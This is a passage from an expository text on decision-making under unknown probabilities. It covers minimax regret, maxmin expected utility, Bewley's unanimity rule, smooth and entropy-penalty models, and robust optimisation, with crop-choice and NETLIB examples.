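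She might have a reason to refuse. If she tosses the coin before the draw and it lands on black, she is left holding a bet with an unknown chance, which is what she wanted to avoid. A Bayesian doesn't care about the order. Monet and Vergopoulos (2023) point out in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty* that the standard framework assumes the unknown state resolves before the coin does, which rules out some plausible choices by people who dislike unknown chances. The grower can't wait for the summer to resolve before she runs her lottery, because she has to sow first. If the lottery comes up A, her largest regret is 6, and she may wish she had sown B.

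Explaining the situation doesn't seem to make people less averse to ambiguity. In an experiment reported in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (2024), subjects did not fully understand their choices. Further clarification moved them towards the choices that models of ambiguity aversion predict, whether or not a prior could also explain those choices.

Sometimes, though, the randomness comes from the situation, and the decision maker doesn't need to toss a coin. Greinecker and Kuzmics consider a trader who can buy or sell up to one unit of an asset that will turn out to be worth 1 or −1. If she knows the price but is unsure of the probabilities, she may refuse to trade over a whole range of prices. Now suppose she must leave instructions before she knows the price, which is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1 and carries no information about the asset's value. She plans not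 to trade at prices between −0.5 and 0.5. If she instead bought at prices between −0.5 and 0 and sold at prices between 0 and 0.5, she would be as likely to make an extra purchase as an extra sale, at mean prices of −0.25 and 0.25. That would add 0.125 to her expected profit whichever value the asset takes, so this plan dominates her cautious one without a coin toss. Greinecker and Kuzmics prove that this holds much more generally, and that when traders can leave such instructions, a prior can explain any trading behaviour that dislike of ambiguity can.

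### From choices to beliefs

Ramsey and de Finetti measured a person's beliefs by the whole pattern of that person's bets, so a Bayesian who follows them accepts inferring beliefs from choices. But the complete-class theorem concerns one choice from one menu, and the same person's choices from two menus may need different priors.

Adding the seed merchant's crop E, which pays 20 in a mixed summer and nothing otherwise, changes which priors could justify the grower's choice. Without E, the grower who minimises her largest regret uses the lottery over A and C. A person with a prior would do that only if A and C tied for first place, which requires the chance of a mixed summer to be at most 2/7, or about 0.29. With E available, the lottery that minimises her largest regret gives A a chance of 18/35 and E a chance of 17/35. A and E can tie for first place only if the chance of a mixed summer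 is just over 0.30 or more. No prior therefore justifies both lotteries, even though adding E gives her no evidence about the weather. The least-favourable prior changes from one in which mixed summers never happen to (17/35, 18/35, 0), in which dry summers never happen.

Under maximin, a change in payoffs can have a similar effect. In the original table, every least-favourable prior gives a wet summer a chance of 1/3 or less. Once the grower must pay the drainage charge of 20 in wet summers, the only least-favourable prior makes a wet summer certain. Yet the charge is the same for every crop, so someone with a settled prior would have no reason to switch crops.

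A Bayesian can use these examples to criticise the rules. If a grower's choices fit one view of the weather before she opens a catalogue and another afterwards, something is wrong with how she chooses. This objection is fair, and it is close to Chernoff's complaint about minimax regret. But it is hard to reconcile with the claim that she was hiding a prior, because a grower with a hidden prior would have kept to it.

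Often no single prior can be attributed to the grower. C is best under (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), under certainty of a dry summer and under certainty of a mixed one, and all three priors are least favourable. For regret, the least-favourable prior (1/3, 0, 2/3) is unique, but few growers would agree that mixed summers are impossible. A grower who did believe this prior would have no need for the lottery, because A and C would both score 6 and she could just sow A. The grower who minimises her largest regret does care about the lottery's odds of 2/3 and 1/3, because they equalise her expected regret in wet and dry summers, a reason that does not come from the prior.

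Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, separates choices from preferences. Someone who follows Wald may have preferences that do not fit subjective expected utility and still always choose as if she were maximising it. Ellsberg's three-colour urn can illustrate this. People usually bet on red over black, and on black or yellow over red or yellow. If the experimenter draws one ball and tosses a coin to decide which of the two chosen bets to pay out, these choices win with a chance of exactly one half whatever the ball's colour. Someone who thought red and black equally likely would have the same chance of winning with every combination of choices, so the usual combination would be among her best. Her prior therefore fits the usual choices, although no prior fits the strict preferences that Ellsberg's subjects reported.

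The economist Nehring (2016) makes a related point about theorems that represent behaviour by a formula. Their official purpose is to redescribe the behaviour compactly, not to explain it. We can tell from the payoff table alone that some prior would justify sowing B, and this would be true even if the grower had chosen B because she liked the packet. To test whether she holds that prior, we would have to ask her or watch her other bets.

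### Stating the prior

A Bayesian can drop the claim that the grower has hidden beliefs and still advise her to work out which priors favour B before she sows it. The harvest depends on which crop she sows, however she chose it, so B is a bad choice if every prior that favours it is absurd. B is best only if the chance of a wet summer is between 1/8 and 2/7. If she thinks wet summers are more common than that, minimising her largest regret is a poor reason to sow B.

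I find this the most persuasive part of the Bayesian case.

It requires only that the grower find one believable prior among those that favour her crop, not that she accept she held that prior all along.

The harder demand is that she then pick one prior and act on it. Gilboa (2014), in *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm*, imagines himself on trial before a jury that wants a prior probability of his guilt. If the jurors ask his mother, she answers zero, and no evidence can convict him. If they ask someone who dislikes him, a little evidence will be enough. Stating these priors openly does not make either less arbitrary. Gilboa concludes that people face a trade-off. With a prior, their decisions are coherent but may depend on a number they cannot defend. Some may reasonably prefer a rule that satisfies weaker axioms and needs fewer arbitrary choices.

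The grower may need only a rough opinion about the chance of a wet summer, not a full prior. If that chance is below 1/8, C is best however she divides the remaining probability between mixed and dry summers. If it is above 1/3, A is best however she divides it. She would need a finer prior, or a rule that does without one, only if her opinion fell between those figures or she had none.

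## Choosing with a set of priors

Someone who cannot settle on one prior may still rule out many. The grower might be confident that the chance of a wet summer is between 0.20 and 0.50 inclusive, but have no reason to favour any particular figure in that range. The priors she has not ruled out form a credal set. Theorists usually assume that this set is closed, meaning it includes its endpoints, and convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of any two of its members.

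A set of priors can reflect how much evidence there is for a probability, which a single prior leaves out. Gilboa and Marinacci recount an example from the economist David Schmeidler, who imagined two coins. Long testing has shown that one is fair, and nobody knows anything about the other. A Bayesian would probably give heads a probability of one half for both coins, based on evidence for the first and for lack of anything better for the second. With credal sets, the tested coin's set contains only one half, while the untested coin's set might contain every value from 0 to 1.

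Each option now has many expected payoffs, one for each prior in the set P. The lower expectation is the smallest of them:

L(a) = min over p in P of Σ p(s) u(a, s)

The maxmin expected utility rule is to choose the option with the highest lower expectation. If P contains a single prior, this is ordinary expected utility. If P contains every possible prior, an option's lower expectation is its worst payoff, and the rule becomes Wald's maximin. Hurwicz had already suggested a rule of this kind in 1951.

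Ranking bets by their lowest chance of winning accounts for the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn, which no single prior can do. The urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. In the first choice, the lowest chance of winning is 1/3 for a bet on red and 0 for a bet on black. In the second, it is 1/3 for a bet on red or yellow and 2/3 for a bet on black or yellow. Someone who compares these minimums therefore chooses red in the first case and black or yellow in the second, as most people do. Her choices fit no single prior because she judges different bets by different priors. She judges the bet on black as if the urn had no black balls, and the bet on red or yellow as if it had no yellow ones.

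### Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms

In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler proved a counterpart for this rule to Savage's theorem for expected utility. In their setting, people can mix options using known odds. For example, an even mix of two crops pays, in each summer, the average of what the two would pay. Expected utility there depends on the independence axiom, under which a person who prefers f to g must also prefer a mix of f and any third option h to the same mix of g and h.

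Gilboa and Schmeidler replaced independence with two weaker axioms.

- Certainty independence applies the same requirement only when h pays the same in every state.
- Uncertainty aversion requires that if two options are equally good, any mix of them is at least as good as either. (Milnor's convexity axiom is much the same.)

Suppose one crop pays 12 in a wet summer and nothing otherwise, another pays nothing in a wet summer and 12 otherwise, and the chance of a wet summer is between 0.3 and 0.7. Each crop has a lower expectation of 3.6, so the grower finds them equally good. An even mix of the two pays 6 in any summer, so its lower expectation is 6. Full independence would require her to value the mix no more highly than either crop alone, but she prefers it because mixing removes her exposure to the unknown probability.

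A crop that pays 6 every summer cannot hedge anything. If she mixes it evenly with each of the two risky crops, one mix pays 9 in a wet summer and 3 otherwise, and the other pays 3 in a wet summer and 9 otherwise. Both mixes have a lower expectation of 4.8, so they are still equally good, as certainty independence requires.

The theorem also requires some familiar conditions. Preferences must be complete and transitive, an option that is at least as good in every state must be at least as good overall, small changes in a mix must not make preferences jump, and the person must not be indifferent among all options. Someone's preferences satisfy these conditions and the two new axioms if and only if she ranks options by their lower expectations, for some utility function and some closed, convex set of priors. The set is unique, and it contains just one prior exactly when her preferences also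 satisfy full independence.

Like Savage's theorem, this one derives beliefs from preferences, so it cannot help an undecided grower to find her set.

### How far the set decides the result

Suppose the chance of a wet summer lies between some lower bound and 0.50, with the remaining probability split equally between mixed and dry summers. The expected values of A and B rise with the chance of a wet summer, and C always yields 6, so the lower bound determines each option's lower expectation.

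| Lower end | Crop A | Crop B | Crop C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4.80 | 5.40 | 6 | C |
| 0.27 | 5.96 | 6.07 | 6 | B |
| 0.30 | 6.45 | 6.35 | 6 | A |

A grower with a single prior faced the same thresholds. If she could not say whether the chance of a wet summer was 0.27 or 0.30, it is hard to see how she could say which was the lowest credible chance. Raising the upper end of the range, for example from 0.50 to 0.90, would not change any entry in the table.

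The prior that gives a crop its lowest expectation depends on the payoffs, so her rule differs from using a single pessimistic prior. Suppose her set runs from 0.20 to 0.50 and the drainage charge of 20 in wet summers returns. Wet summers are now bad for every crop, so the upper end of the set gives the lower expectations, which are −0.25 for A, −1.75 for B and −4 for C. She switches from C to A, as she did under maximin. If her set ran only from 0.20 to 0.25, she would choose C with or without the charge.

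Someone who finds the lowest expectation too pessimistic can take a weighted average of it and the highest, as Hurwicz did with payoffs. For the set of priors from 0.20 to 0.50, the grower sows C if the weight on the lowest expectation is above about 0.79, A if it is below about 0.71, and B in between. Gilboa and Marinacci warn that this natural idea has been surprisingly hard to derive from axioms. One attempt turned out to permit only the weights 0 and 1 when there are finitely many states.

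### Leaving some options unranked

Another way to use a set of priors is to prefer one option to another only if it has a higher expected payoff under every prior in the set. Truman Bewley developed this rule in a 1986 paper, later published as Bewley (2002), *Knightian decision theory. Part I*. He dropped the axiom that a person can compare any two options.

With a set from 0.20 to 0.50, the grower cannot rank any of her three crops above another. With a set from 0.30 to 0.50, she prefers A to both B and C. To get a decision when the priors disagree, Bewley assumed inertia, meaning that a person keeps to her existing plan, the status quo, unless a new option is better under every prior. With the set from 0.20 to 0.50, a grower who has always sown C therefore continues with C, while a neighbour with the same beliefs who has always sown A continues with A.

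Bewley wanted to explain why people who disagree so rarely bet against each other. Two Bayesians with different probabilities for a wet summer can always find odds that both think favourable. In Bewley's theory, two people bet only if one's lowest probability for the event is above the other's highest. A grower whose probabilities for a wet summer range from 0.20 to 0.50 would buy a ticket worth 1 in a wet summer only for less than 0.20, and would sell one only for more than 0.50. Bewley thought that such gaps might explain missing insurance markets and rigid wages. He wrote that he had come to the theory through "exasperation and defeat" in trying to explain wages by other means.

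Critics say that incomplete preferences leave people open to a "money pump", in which someone pays a small fee to swap A for B, then swaps B for C and C for A, and ends up with A and less money. Inertia prevents this because she swaps only when the new position is better under every prior, and a series of such improvements can't take her back to A with less money.

Bewley conceded that inertia is consistent with rationality but does not follow from it. Keeping to the status quo may describe organisations well, but Gilboa and Marinacci note that many theorists find it less than rational. The theory also fails to predict Ellsberg's choices. It does not rank a bet on red against a bet on black, because the chance of black may be above or below one third, and inertia applies only if the bettor already holds one of the bets. Bewley considered it an advantage of Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule that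 it does predict these choices.

If we remove inertia and keep the unanimous ranking, we get maximality, a rule that permits any option that no single alternative beats under every prior. In *Maximal Cluelessness*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen calls it a permissive principle for deep uncertainty. He argues that if the indirect effects of our actions are hugely important and very hard to foresee, a plausible rule of this kind conflicts with many of the priorities proposed by effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can.

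The philosopher Isaac Levi set a stricter test, E-admissibility, under which an option is permissible only if it is best under at least one prior in the set. A compromise option can pass maximality but fail this test. Suppose the seed merchant has sold out of B and offers crop G, which pays 9, 5 and 4. If the chance of a wet summer ranges from 0.20 to 0.50 across the set, G beats A when that chance is below 0.25 and beats C when it is above 1/3. Neither A nor C beats G under every prior, so G passes maximality. But G is not E-admissible, because at least one of them beats it under each prior.

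The difference disappears if she can use lotteries. A lottery that picks A with probability 0.3 and C with probability 0.7 scores 5.64 at the lower end and about 7.13 at the upper end, compared with 5.40 and 6.75 for G. The lottery beats G under every prior in the set, so maximality now rules out G too. This is the reasoning behind the complete-class theorem, applied to a smaller set of priors.

Neither rule helps the grower much with her original three crops, because A, B and C are each best somewhere between 0.20 and 0.50 and so are all permissible. The online post *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* looks for further guidance in how strongly a set of priors supports each option. A reader of the post doubted that the set contains any usable information beyond the points on which all its priors agree. If it did, the reader argued, any plausible rule would have to use that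 information, and maximality would be wrong because it ignores it. The models that treat some priors as more important than others rest on the assumption that this extra information exists.

### Weighting or penalising the priors

The economists Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed one such model in 2005. The person has a second-order prior μ, which gives a weight to each prior p, and scores an option by

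V(a) = Σ μ(p) φ(expected payoff of a under p)

where φ is an increasing function. If φ is a straight line, the weights merge all the priors into a single average one, and the result is ordinary expected utility. If φ bends downwards, a low expected payoff under one prior counts for more than an equally large gain under another. Theorists call this the smooth model because its scores, unlike lower expectations, usually change without kinks as payoffs change.

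Suppose the grower gives equal weight to a wet-summer chance of 0.20 and one of 0.50, and let φ(x) = −(1/α)e^(−αx), where α measures her aversion to ambiguity. She sows A if α is 0.2, B if α is 1, and C if α is 2. As α approaches 0, she behaves like a Bayesian with the average prior. As α grows without limit, her choices approach those of someone who ranks options by their lower expectations.

The model is attractive because it separates her information, described by μ, from her attitude to it, described by φ. But she has to supply μ, so a grower who found it arbitrary to choose a probability for wet summers must now choose probabilities for the possible values of that probability. Gilboa and Marinacci recognise that this is a demanding requirement.

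The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent started from a different worry. Their decision maker has one reference model, q, and suspects that it is only approximately right. She considers every prior p, but adds a penalty that grows with its distance from q:

V(a) = min over p of [expected payoff of a under p + θ R(p‖q)]

Here R(p‖q) is the relative entropy, Σ p(s) ln(p(s)/q(s)), which is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. Because the penalty is added to the payoff, a prior far from q lowers the score only if its expected payoff is low enough to outweigh the penalty. A large θ expresses confidence in the reference model. If q gives the three summers equal probabilities, the grower sows A when θ is 100, B when it is 50 and C when it is 10.

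A decision maker of this kind violates certainty independence. Suppose θ is 10 and the grower moves nine tenths of her land to a use with a fixed return, leaving a tenth for one of the three crops. She now prefers A to C, because the differences between good and bad summers have shrunk while the penalty has not. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, moving the land could not change her preference. Being less cautious when less is at stake is arguably sensible.

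Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini showed in 2006 that both rules belong to one family, in which the penalty can be any suitable convex function of the prior. For maxmin expected utility, the penalty is zero inside the credal set and infinite outside it. A grower can also combine the two rules by taking a set of models and penalising each prior by its distance from the nearest model. She would then allow both for not knowing which of her models is right and for the possibility that all of them are wrong.

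### Objective and subjective rationality

The unanimous ranking is hard to dispute but often gives no answer. Ranking options by their lower expectations always gives an answer, though someone could dispute it. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2009) uses the first ranking to model objective rationality and the second to model subjective rationality. A choice is objectively rational if the decision maker can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince her that it is wrong.

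Gilboa illustrates this with someone whose only aim is to live as long as possible. Avoiding cigarettes is objectively rational for her, because the evidence would persuade any reasonable person. When he wrote in 2014, nobody could prove that using a mobile phone was harmful or safe, so using one and avoiding one were both subjectively rational.

In the formal model, each ranking has its own axioms, and two further axioms connect them. Consistency requires that whenever f is objectively at least as good as g, it is also subjectively at least as good. Caution requires that if f pays the same in every state, it is subjectively at least as good as g unless g is objectively at least as good as f. Together, the axioms imply that the decision maker uses a single credal set for both rankings, applying unanimity for the objective ranking and comparing lower expectations for the subjective one.

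With the set of priors from 0.20 to 0.50, the grower cannot prove to anyone that A is at least as good as C. C gives 6 for certain, so Caution requires her to sow C.

Gilboa and colleagues regard Consistency as fundamental and Caution as only a rather extreme example. Suppose nothing is known about the states, and an option yields a tiny loss in one state and 1 in every other. Some prior makes the exceptional state certain, so the option isn't objectively as good as receiving nothing, and under Caution the decision maker turns it down. She could instead satisfy Consistency by choosing one prior from the set and completing her ranking by expected utility. A Bayesian who accepts the unanimous ranking can therefore accept everything in this scheme except Caution.

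### Soares against the minimum rule

In *Knightian uncertainty*, Nate Soares rejects maxmin expected utility outright. In his main example, a player faces one of two boxes and has no probability for which one it is. She must open drawer A or drawer B. Drawer A gives a 99 percent chance of losing $1,000 and a 1 percent chance of winning a very large prize. Drawer B gives a small sure gain.

| | Box 1 | Box 2 |
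|---|---|---|
| Drawer A | $3 | $5 |
| Drawer B | $2 | $10 |

The lower expectation is $3 for drawer A and $2 for drawer B. So someone who follows the rule, apparently out of caution, opens drawer A and loses $1,000 in 99 cases out of 100. Soares concludes that the rule makes her too defensive about one part of her uncertainty and leaves her reckless about the rest.

His own view that caution belongs in the utilities weakens this example. He would take a sure $100 over a gamble that costs $898 on one face of a thousand-sided die and pays $101 on the others, even though the gamble is worth slightly more on average, because losing $898 hurts more than the extra dollars help. But a person who follows the minimum rule can also convert dollars into utilities. If she dreads losing $1,000, drawer A scores worse than drawer B in both boxes, so she leaves A shut. If the figures in the table are already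 utilities, preferring 3 to 2 is not reckless. The example does show that the rule protects people only against unknown probabilities, not against bad outcomes in general.

It also shows what the player can give up for that protection. By opening drawer A, she gains 1 if she has box 1 and gives up 5 if she has box 2. A Bayesian would do this only if she thought box 1 was more than five times as likely as box 2.

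Soares also asks how to decide which uncertainties to treat defensively. Nobody can prepare for the worst in every respect, since it is always conceivable that the laws of physics are about to change for the worse. A user of the rule therefore has to pick some part of her uncertainty and assume that it will go against her. He thinks this mistakes a gap in her knowledge for a feature of the world. In Ellsberg's urn the choice is clear, because the experimenter announces one proportion and withholds another. The grower would find it harder to choose, because she may have a century of records for hail, ten years for rain and none for a new pest, with no obvious point at which to stop trusting the records.

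In another example, a tennis match is already over and a bettor has no idea who won. If her credal set includes certainty of either result, the lower expectation of a bet on either player is the loss of her whole stake. She would turn down a bet on a player of her choice even at odds of a billion to one in her favour. Tossing a coin to choose the player would make the bet acceptable to her, as it does with Ellsberg's urn, but this wouldn't help if the bookmaker offered a bet on only one of the players. Such absurd decisions are a reason against using sets that wide as well as against the rule.

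Soares's last challenge is "Why ain't you rich?" Over many games in which nature is not hostile, the Bayesian takes good bets that the cautious player declines, and ends up with more money. This counts strongly against anyone who always keeps the same credal set. Someone who narrowed her set as results came in would gradually start accepting the same bets, although that depends on how she updates it. Soares allows that the rule can be a useful habit for people, who tend to be overconfident and for whom each extra dollar matters less than the last.

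### Gilboa against a single prior

Gilboa begins his case for a set of priors by arguing that choosing a single prior is arbitrary. Suppose one person thinks an event has a probability of 0.6 and another thinks 0.4, and neither can persuade the other. Nobody can prove the first person wrong, but she may well ask herself why she is so sure of a number she cannot justify.

In another of his examples, someone walking across a university campus sees a sign for a talk called "Arbodytes and Cyclophines" and has to state the probability that all Arbodytes are Cyclophines. The subject could be microbiology, mathematics or ancient history. As with the summers, equal weights are not neutral. A Bayesian cannot say "I do not know" without also quantifying her ignorance.

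Soares agrees that people's probabilities are imprecise and that they should expect to revise them. But he argues that a person has to act anyway, that declining a bet is also an action, and that she should therefore use the best number she has. Gilboa accepts that people have to act, but denies that this determines which method they should use, since someone who uses lower expectations also acts.

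They disagree about which fault is worse. A Bayesian satisfies independence but relies on a number she may be unable to defend. A grower who follows the minimum rule gives up independence, and in the crop table she still needs a number, the lower end of her set. If that number is as arbitrary as a prior would have been, she has given up independence and gained nothing. Gilboa's argument therefore succeeds only where people can defend a set better than they can defend a single prior.

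### Where the set comes from

The rules of Ellsberg's game fix the set of priors exactly. In other cases, partial evidence limits it. Gilboa and Marinacci describe someone who has learned only that, if state 1 does not occur, state 2 has a probability of at least 2/3. Her set contains every prior that makes state 2 at least twice as likely as state 3. The five heart-disease calculators gave John a range that he could defend more easily than any single figure inside it, though a sixth calculator might extend the range. A person can also start with one prior and include every prior within a chosen distance of it, but she then has to justify the distance.

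The other way to obtain a set is to infer it from a person's choices, as in the 1989 theorem. The inferred set reflects both what she knows and her attitude to uncertainty. Someone who bets on a coin as though heads had a probability of exactly one half may know that the coin is fair, or may know nothing about it and not mind the uncertainty. Gajdos, Hayashi, Tallon and Vergnaud separated knowledge from attitude with a model in which the evidence supports one set of priors and the person applies the minimum rule to a smaller set inside it. Her attitude to uncertainty determines how much smaller that set is.

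This distinction answers one common complaint about the rule but makes another harder to answer. If the set contains every prior the evidence allows, judging each option by its worst prior seems almost paranoid. If a less fearful person uses a smaller set, the rule need not be extreme, but the evidence no longer determines which set she should use.

An error in the set also matters more under some rules than under others. If the grower makes her set too wide, the unanimous ranking may fail to rank some of her options, but it will not reverse any comparison the correct set would have supported. Under the minimum rule, lowering the bottom of the range from 0.30 to 0.20 changes her choice from A to C, even though A is better than C under every prior in the narrower set.

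## Robust optimisation over parameters and distributions

The grower has three crops and can compare them by hand at each end of her range. A refinery planner has to set thousands of quantities at once, using approximate figures for costs, yields and capacities. Each figure may lie anywhere in an interval, so there are infinitely many states, too many to list in a table. Robust optimisation applies the worst-case rule to problems of this size. The planner specifies a set of parameter values, called the uncertainty set, and looks for the best plan that works for all of them.

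*Robust Optimization*, by Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, shows how much small errors can matter, using the problem PILOT4 from the public NETLIB test collection. PILOT4 is a linear program, in which the objective and every constraint are sums of variables multiplied by fixed coefficients. It has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. One constraint requires a sum to be at least 23.4. The optimal solution meets this minimum exactly, with one variable contributing about 104,958 and the other terms subtracting about 104,935.

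Coefficients in those other terms, such as 8.598819, are presumably measurements or forecasts. If each is wrong by 0.1 percent in the unfavourable direction, the sum falls short by about 105, or 450 percent of the required amount. With random errors of up to 0.1 percent, the solution violated the constraint in half the trials, and in 18 percent it fell short by more than 150 percent of the required amount.

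### The robust counterpart

Write x for the plan, c · x for its cost and Ax ≤ b for the constraints. If the data (c, A, b) may lie anywhere in an uncertainty set U, the robust counterpart is the problem

min over x of [max over (c, A, b) in U of c · x], subject to Ax ≤ b for every (c, A, b) in U

Ben-Tal and colleagues derive this definition from three assumptions. The planner must fix every variable before she learns the data. She is responsible for the consequences only if the data lie in U. When the data do lie in U, she cannot tolerate any constraint violation.

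A constraint that must hold for every possible parameter value amounts to infinitely many constraints, but often only one of them matters. Suppose a farm has 60 units of water and plants x₁ hectares of wheat and x₂ of beans. Wheat needs 4 units per hectare, give or take 1, and beans need 3, give or take 0.5. Areas can't be negative, so the worst case is always that both crops need the most water per hectare, 5 units for wheat and 3.5 for beans. A plan that satisfies 5x₁ + 3.5x₂ ≤ 60 therefore stays within the water limit for every other pair of values.

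Some variables can be negative, for instance net purchases of grain, and then the lowest coefficient is the dangerous one. In general, if coefficient j lies within d_j of a nominal value ā_j, the worst case adds d_j|x_j| to the left side of the constraint, which becomes

Σ ā_j x_j + Σ d_j |x_j| ≤ b

The new term sums each deviation times the absolute value of its variable. To keep the problem linear, the planner replaces |x_j| with a new variable y_j and requires −y_j ≤ x_j ≤ y_j. A. L. Soyster studied this version in 1973.

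An interval set lets every coefficient take its worst value at the same time, which is very unlikely if the errors are unrelated. An ellipsoidal set excludes its corners. In the simplest form, coefficient j equals ā_j + Ωσ_j ζ_j, where σ_j is the standard deviation of its error, Ω is a safety factor that the planner chooses, and the squares of the ζ_j add up to at most 1. The constraint becomes

Σ ā_j x_j + Ω √(Σ σ_j² x_j²) ≤ b

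because the sum of the products ζ_j σ_j x_j can't exceed the square root of the sum of the (σ_j x_j)². On the farm, suppose Ωσ_j is 1 for wheat and 0.5 for beans, so that either crop alone can still reach its highest need. Seven hectares of each crop then use at most 56.8 units of water, compared with 59.5 under the interval set. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, showed that this kind of set leads to a conic quadratic program, a slightly more general type of problem that computers also solve efficiently.

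If the errors are normally distributed, the chance of breaking the constraint is at most exp(−Ω²/2), or about one in a million when Ω is 5.24. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002) warn in their survey *Robust optimization* against relying on such figures without strong reasons to think that the errors are random and that large ones are rare.

### A budget for deviations

The operations researchers Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed another set in 2004, which also excludes simultaneous worst cases but keeps the problem linear. The planner chooses a budget Γ. Coefficient j may move by a fraction z_j of its full deviation, and the fractions may add up to at most Γ. For a given plan, the worst extra amount is

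max Σ d_j |x_j| z_j, subject to Σ z_j ≤ Γ and 0 ≤ z_j ≤ 1

A solver can't use this directly, because the constraint now contains another maximisation problem. Every linear program has a dual, a companion problem with the same optimal value, and the dual of this one is

min Γλ + Σ μ_j, subject to λ + μ_j ≥ d_j |x_j|, λ ≥ 0 and μ_j ≥ 0

The minimum can't be smaller than the maximum, since for any permitted values

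Σ d_j |x_j| z_j ≤ Σ (λ + μ_j) z_j ≤ Γλ + Σ μ_j

To see that they are equal when Γ is a whole number, let λ be the Γth largest of the products d_j|x_j|, and let μ_j be the amount by which product j exceeds λ, or zero if it does not. Then Γλ + Σ μ_j is the sum of the Γ largest products, which is also the maximum.

A minimum is below a limit if any one choice of λ and μ_j is below it. The planner can therefore treat λ and the μ_j as extra variables of her own and write

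Σ ā_j x_j + Γλ + Σ μ_j ≤ b

With the inner maximum gone, the problem is an ordinary linear program. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski prove that the same method works for every bounded set described by linear inequalities and, with a mild extra condition, for sets described by certain curved constraints. But with quadratic constraints, even a box of intervals can make the exact counterpart intractable, so planners use a somewhat overcautious approximation. For a box, any plan that the approximation wrongly rejects would fail if the deviations were π/2 times as large, or about 57 percent larger.

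Suppose a project has 100 costs, each nominally 10 and able to rise by 4. The nominal total is 1000 and the full worst case is 1400. With an uncertainty budget of 30, λ is 4 and every μ_j is zero, so the planner sets aside 1000 + 30 × 4 = 1120.

Suppose also that the costs vary independently and that each is as likely to fall by a given amount as to rise by it. Let the change in cost j be 4η_j, with η_j between −1 and 1. The total exceeds 1120 only if the η_j add up to more than 30. For any positive t, the chance of this is at most the expected value of exp(t Σ η_j − 30t), which is at most exp(100t²/2 − 30t) because the changes are independent and symmetric. This bound is smallest at t = 0.3, where it equals exp(−4.5), or about 1.1 percent. For n costs and a budget Γ, the same argument gives a bound of exp(−Γ²/(2n)).

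The 1.1 percent is only an upper limit. If each cost were equally likely to be 6 or 14, the total would exceed 1120 about 0.1 percent of the time. As the number of costs grows, a budget covering a smaller share of them gives the same limit. With 10,000 costs, a budget of 300, or 3 percent of them, is enough.

This guarantee still relies on probability. The planner did not have to state a distribution for any cost, but she did assume that the costs are independent, which is why her reserve can be so small. If all 100 costs depend on the price of fuel and rise or fall by 4 together, the total is 1400 half the time. Without any assumption about probabilities, a reserve of 1120 is certain to be enough only if the rises add up to no more than 120.

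The level of assurance can also determine the choice. Suppose another supplier offers the same 100 items at a fixed price of 11 each, or 1100 in all. A planner who accepts a 5 percent limit on the chance of an overrun needs an uncertainty budget of about 24.5 and a reserve of 1098, so she stays with the variable prices. A planner who requires a 1 percent limit needs a reserve of about 1121, so she chooses the fixed price.

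Ben-Tal and colleagues doubt that planners can usually get the probabilities they would need. In PILOT4, we can perhaps say how measured figures scatter around a true value, but the planner needs the probability of each true value given the measured one. They think this most probably makes no sense, because the true data are fixed, though unknown. A Bayesian would reply that a prior lets the planner calculate this probability, so the dispute is again over whether the planner can justify a prior.

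Ben-Tal and colleagues also question what a probability means to someone who faces a risk once. A person who plays a lottery every week takes part in hundreds of draws, but has only one pension. Knight thought the opposite, that in an isolated case an unmeasured chance should affect conduct just as a measured one does. A worst-case plan has the same difficulty, since it protects the pension holder only if the true values lie in the uncertainty set. Ben-Tal and colleagues accept that even a confidence interval around a measurement assumes that no rare event occurred during the measurement.

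### The price of robustness

A robust plan usually does worse than the nominal optimum if the nominal data are correct. Operations researchers call this loss the price of robustness. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, measured it on 90 NETLIB problems and were surprised to find that the robust solutions lost almost nothing.

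NETLIB does not record which coefficients are uncertain, so they treated a coefficient as exact if it was in an equality constraint or was a fraction with a denominator of 100 or less, and the rest as uncertain. They then solved each problem as published, changed the uncertain coefficients at random by 0.01 percent, and checked whether the solution still met the constraints.

In 13 of the 90 problems, the solution violated some constraint by more than 50 percent of its required value. In six of those the violation was over 100 percent, and in PILOT4 it reached 210,000 percent, on a different constraint from the one described earlier. Robust solutions computed with interval sets gave similar results to those computed with ellipsoidal sets. Protection against errors of 0.1 percent, ten times the size of the errors in the test, never worsened the objective by more than 1 percent.

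The study is good evidence that a published optimum can be useless in practice, and that one can't tell which optima are fragile without checking. It is weaker evidence about how often this happens. Some of the long decimals it treated as uncertain may be exact conversion factors, and Ben-Tal and Nemirovski had no true data to compare the solutions against. In 77 of the problems, no violation exceeded 50 percent. Making the solutions robust worsened the objective value only slightly, probably because these problems have many plans almost as good as the best one. The loss may not stay small for larger errors, as Ben-Tal and Nemirovski note.

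Robustness worsens the nominal result more in their antenna example. A designer gives weights to 40 concentric rings so that the antenna is sensitive in one range of directions and as insensitive as possible in others. With perfect weights, the nominal design has an unwanted sensitivity of 0.018, compared with about 1 in the intended directions. When random errors of up to 0.1 percent affected the weights, its unwanted sensitivity ranged from 97 to 536 in 100 trials. The robust designs had 0.065 with an ellipsoidal set and 0.110 with an interval set, about 3.6 and 6.1 times the nominal value, and the errors hardly changed these figures. Comparing the robust designs with 0.018 exaggerates how much performance they lose, because nobody could have built an antenna that achieved that figure.

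### Scarf's newsvendor

A robust plan gives every value in the uncertainty set the same importance, which can be too cautious for a planner who knows something about which values are likely. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, survey an alternative that works with a set of distributions 𝒫 instead:

min over x of [max over P in 𝒫 of E_P[loss(x, Z)]]

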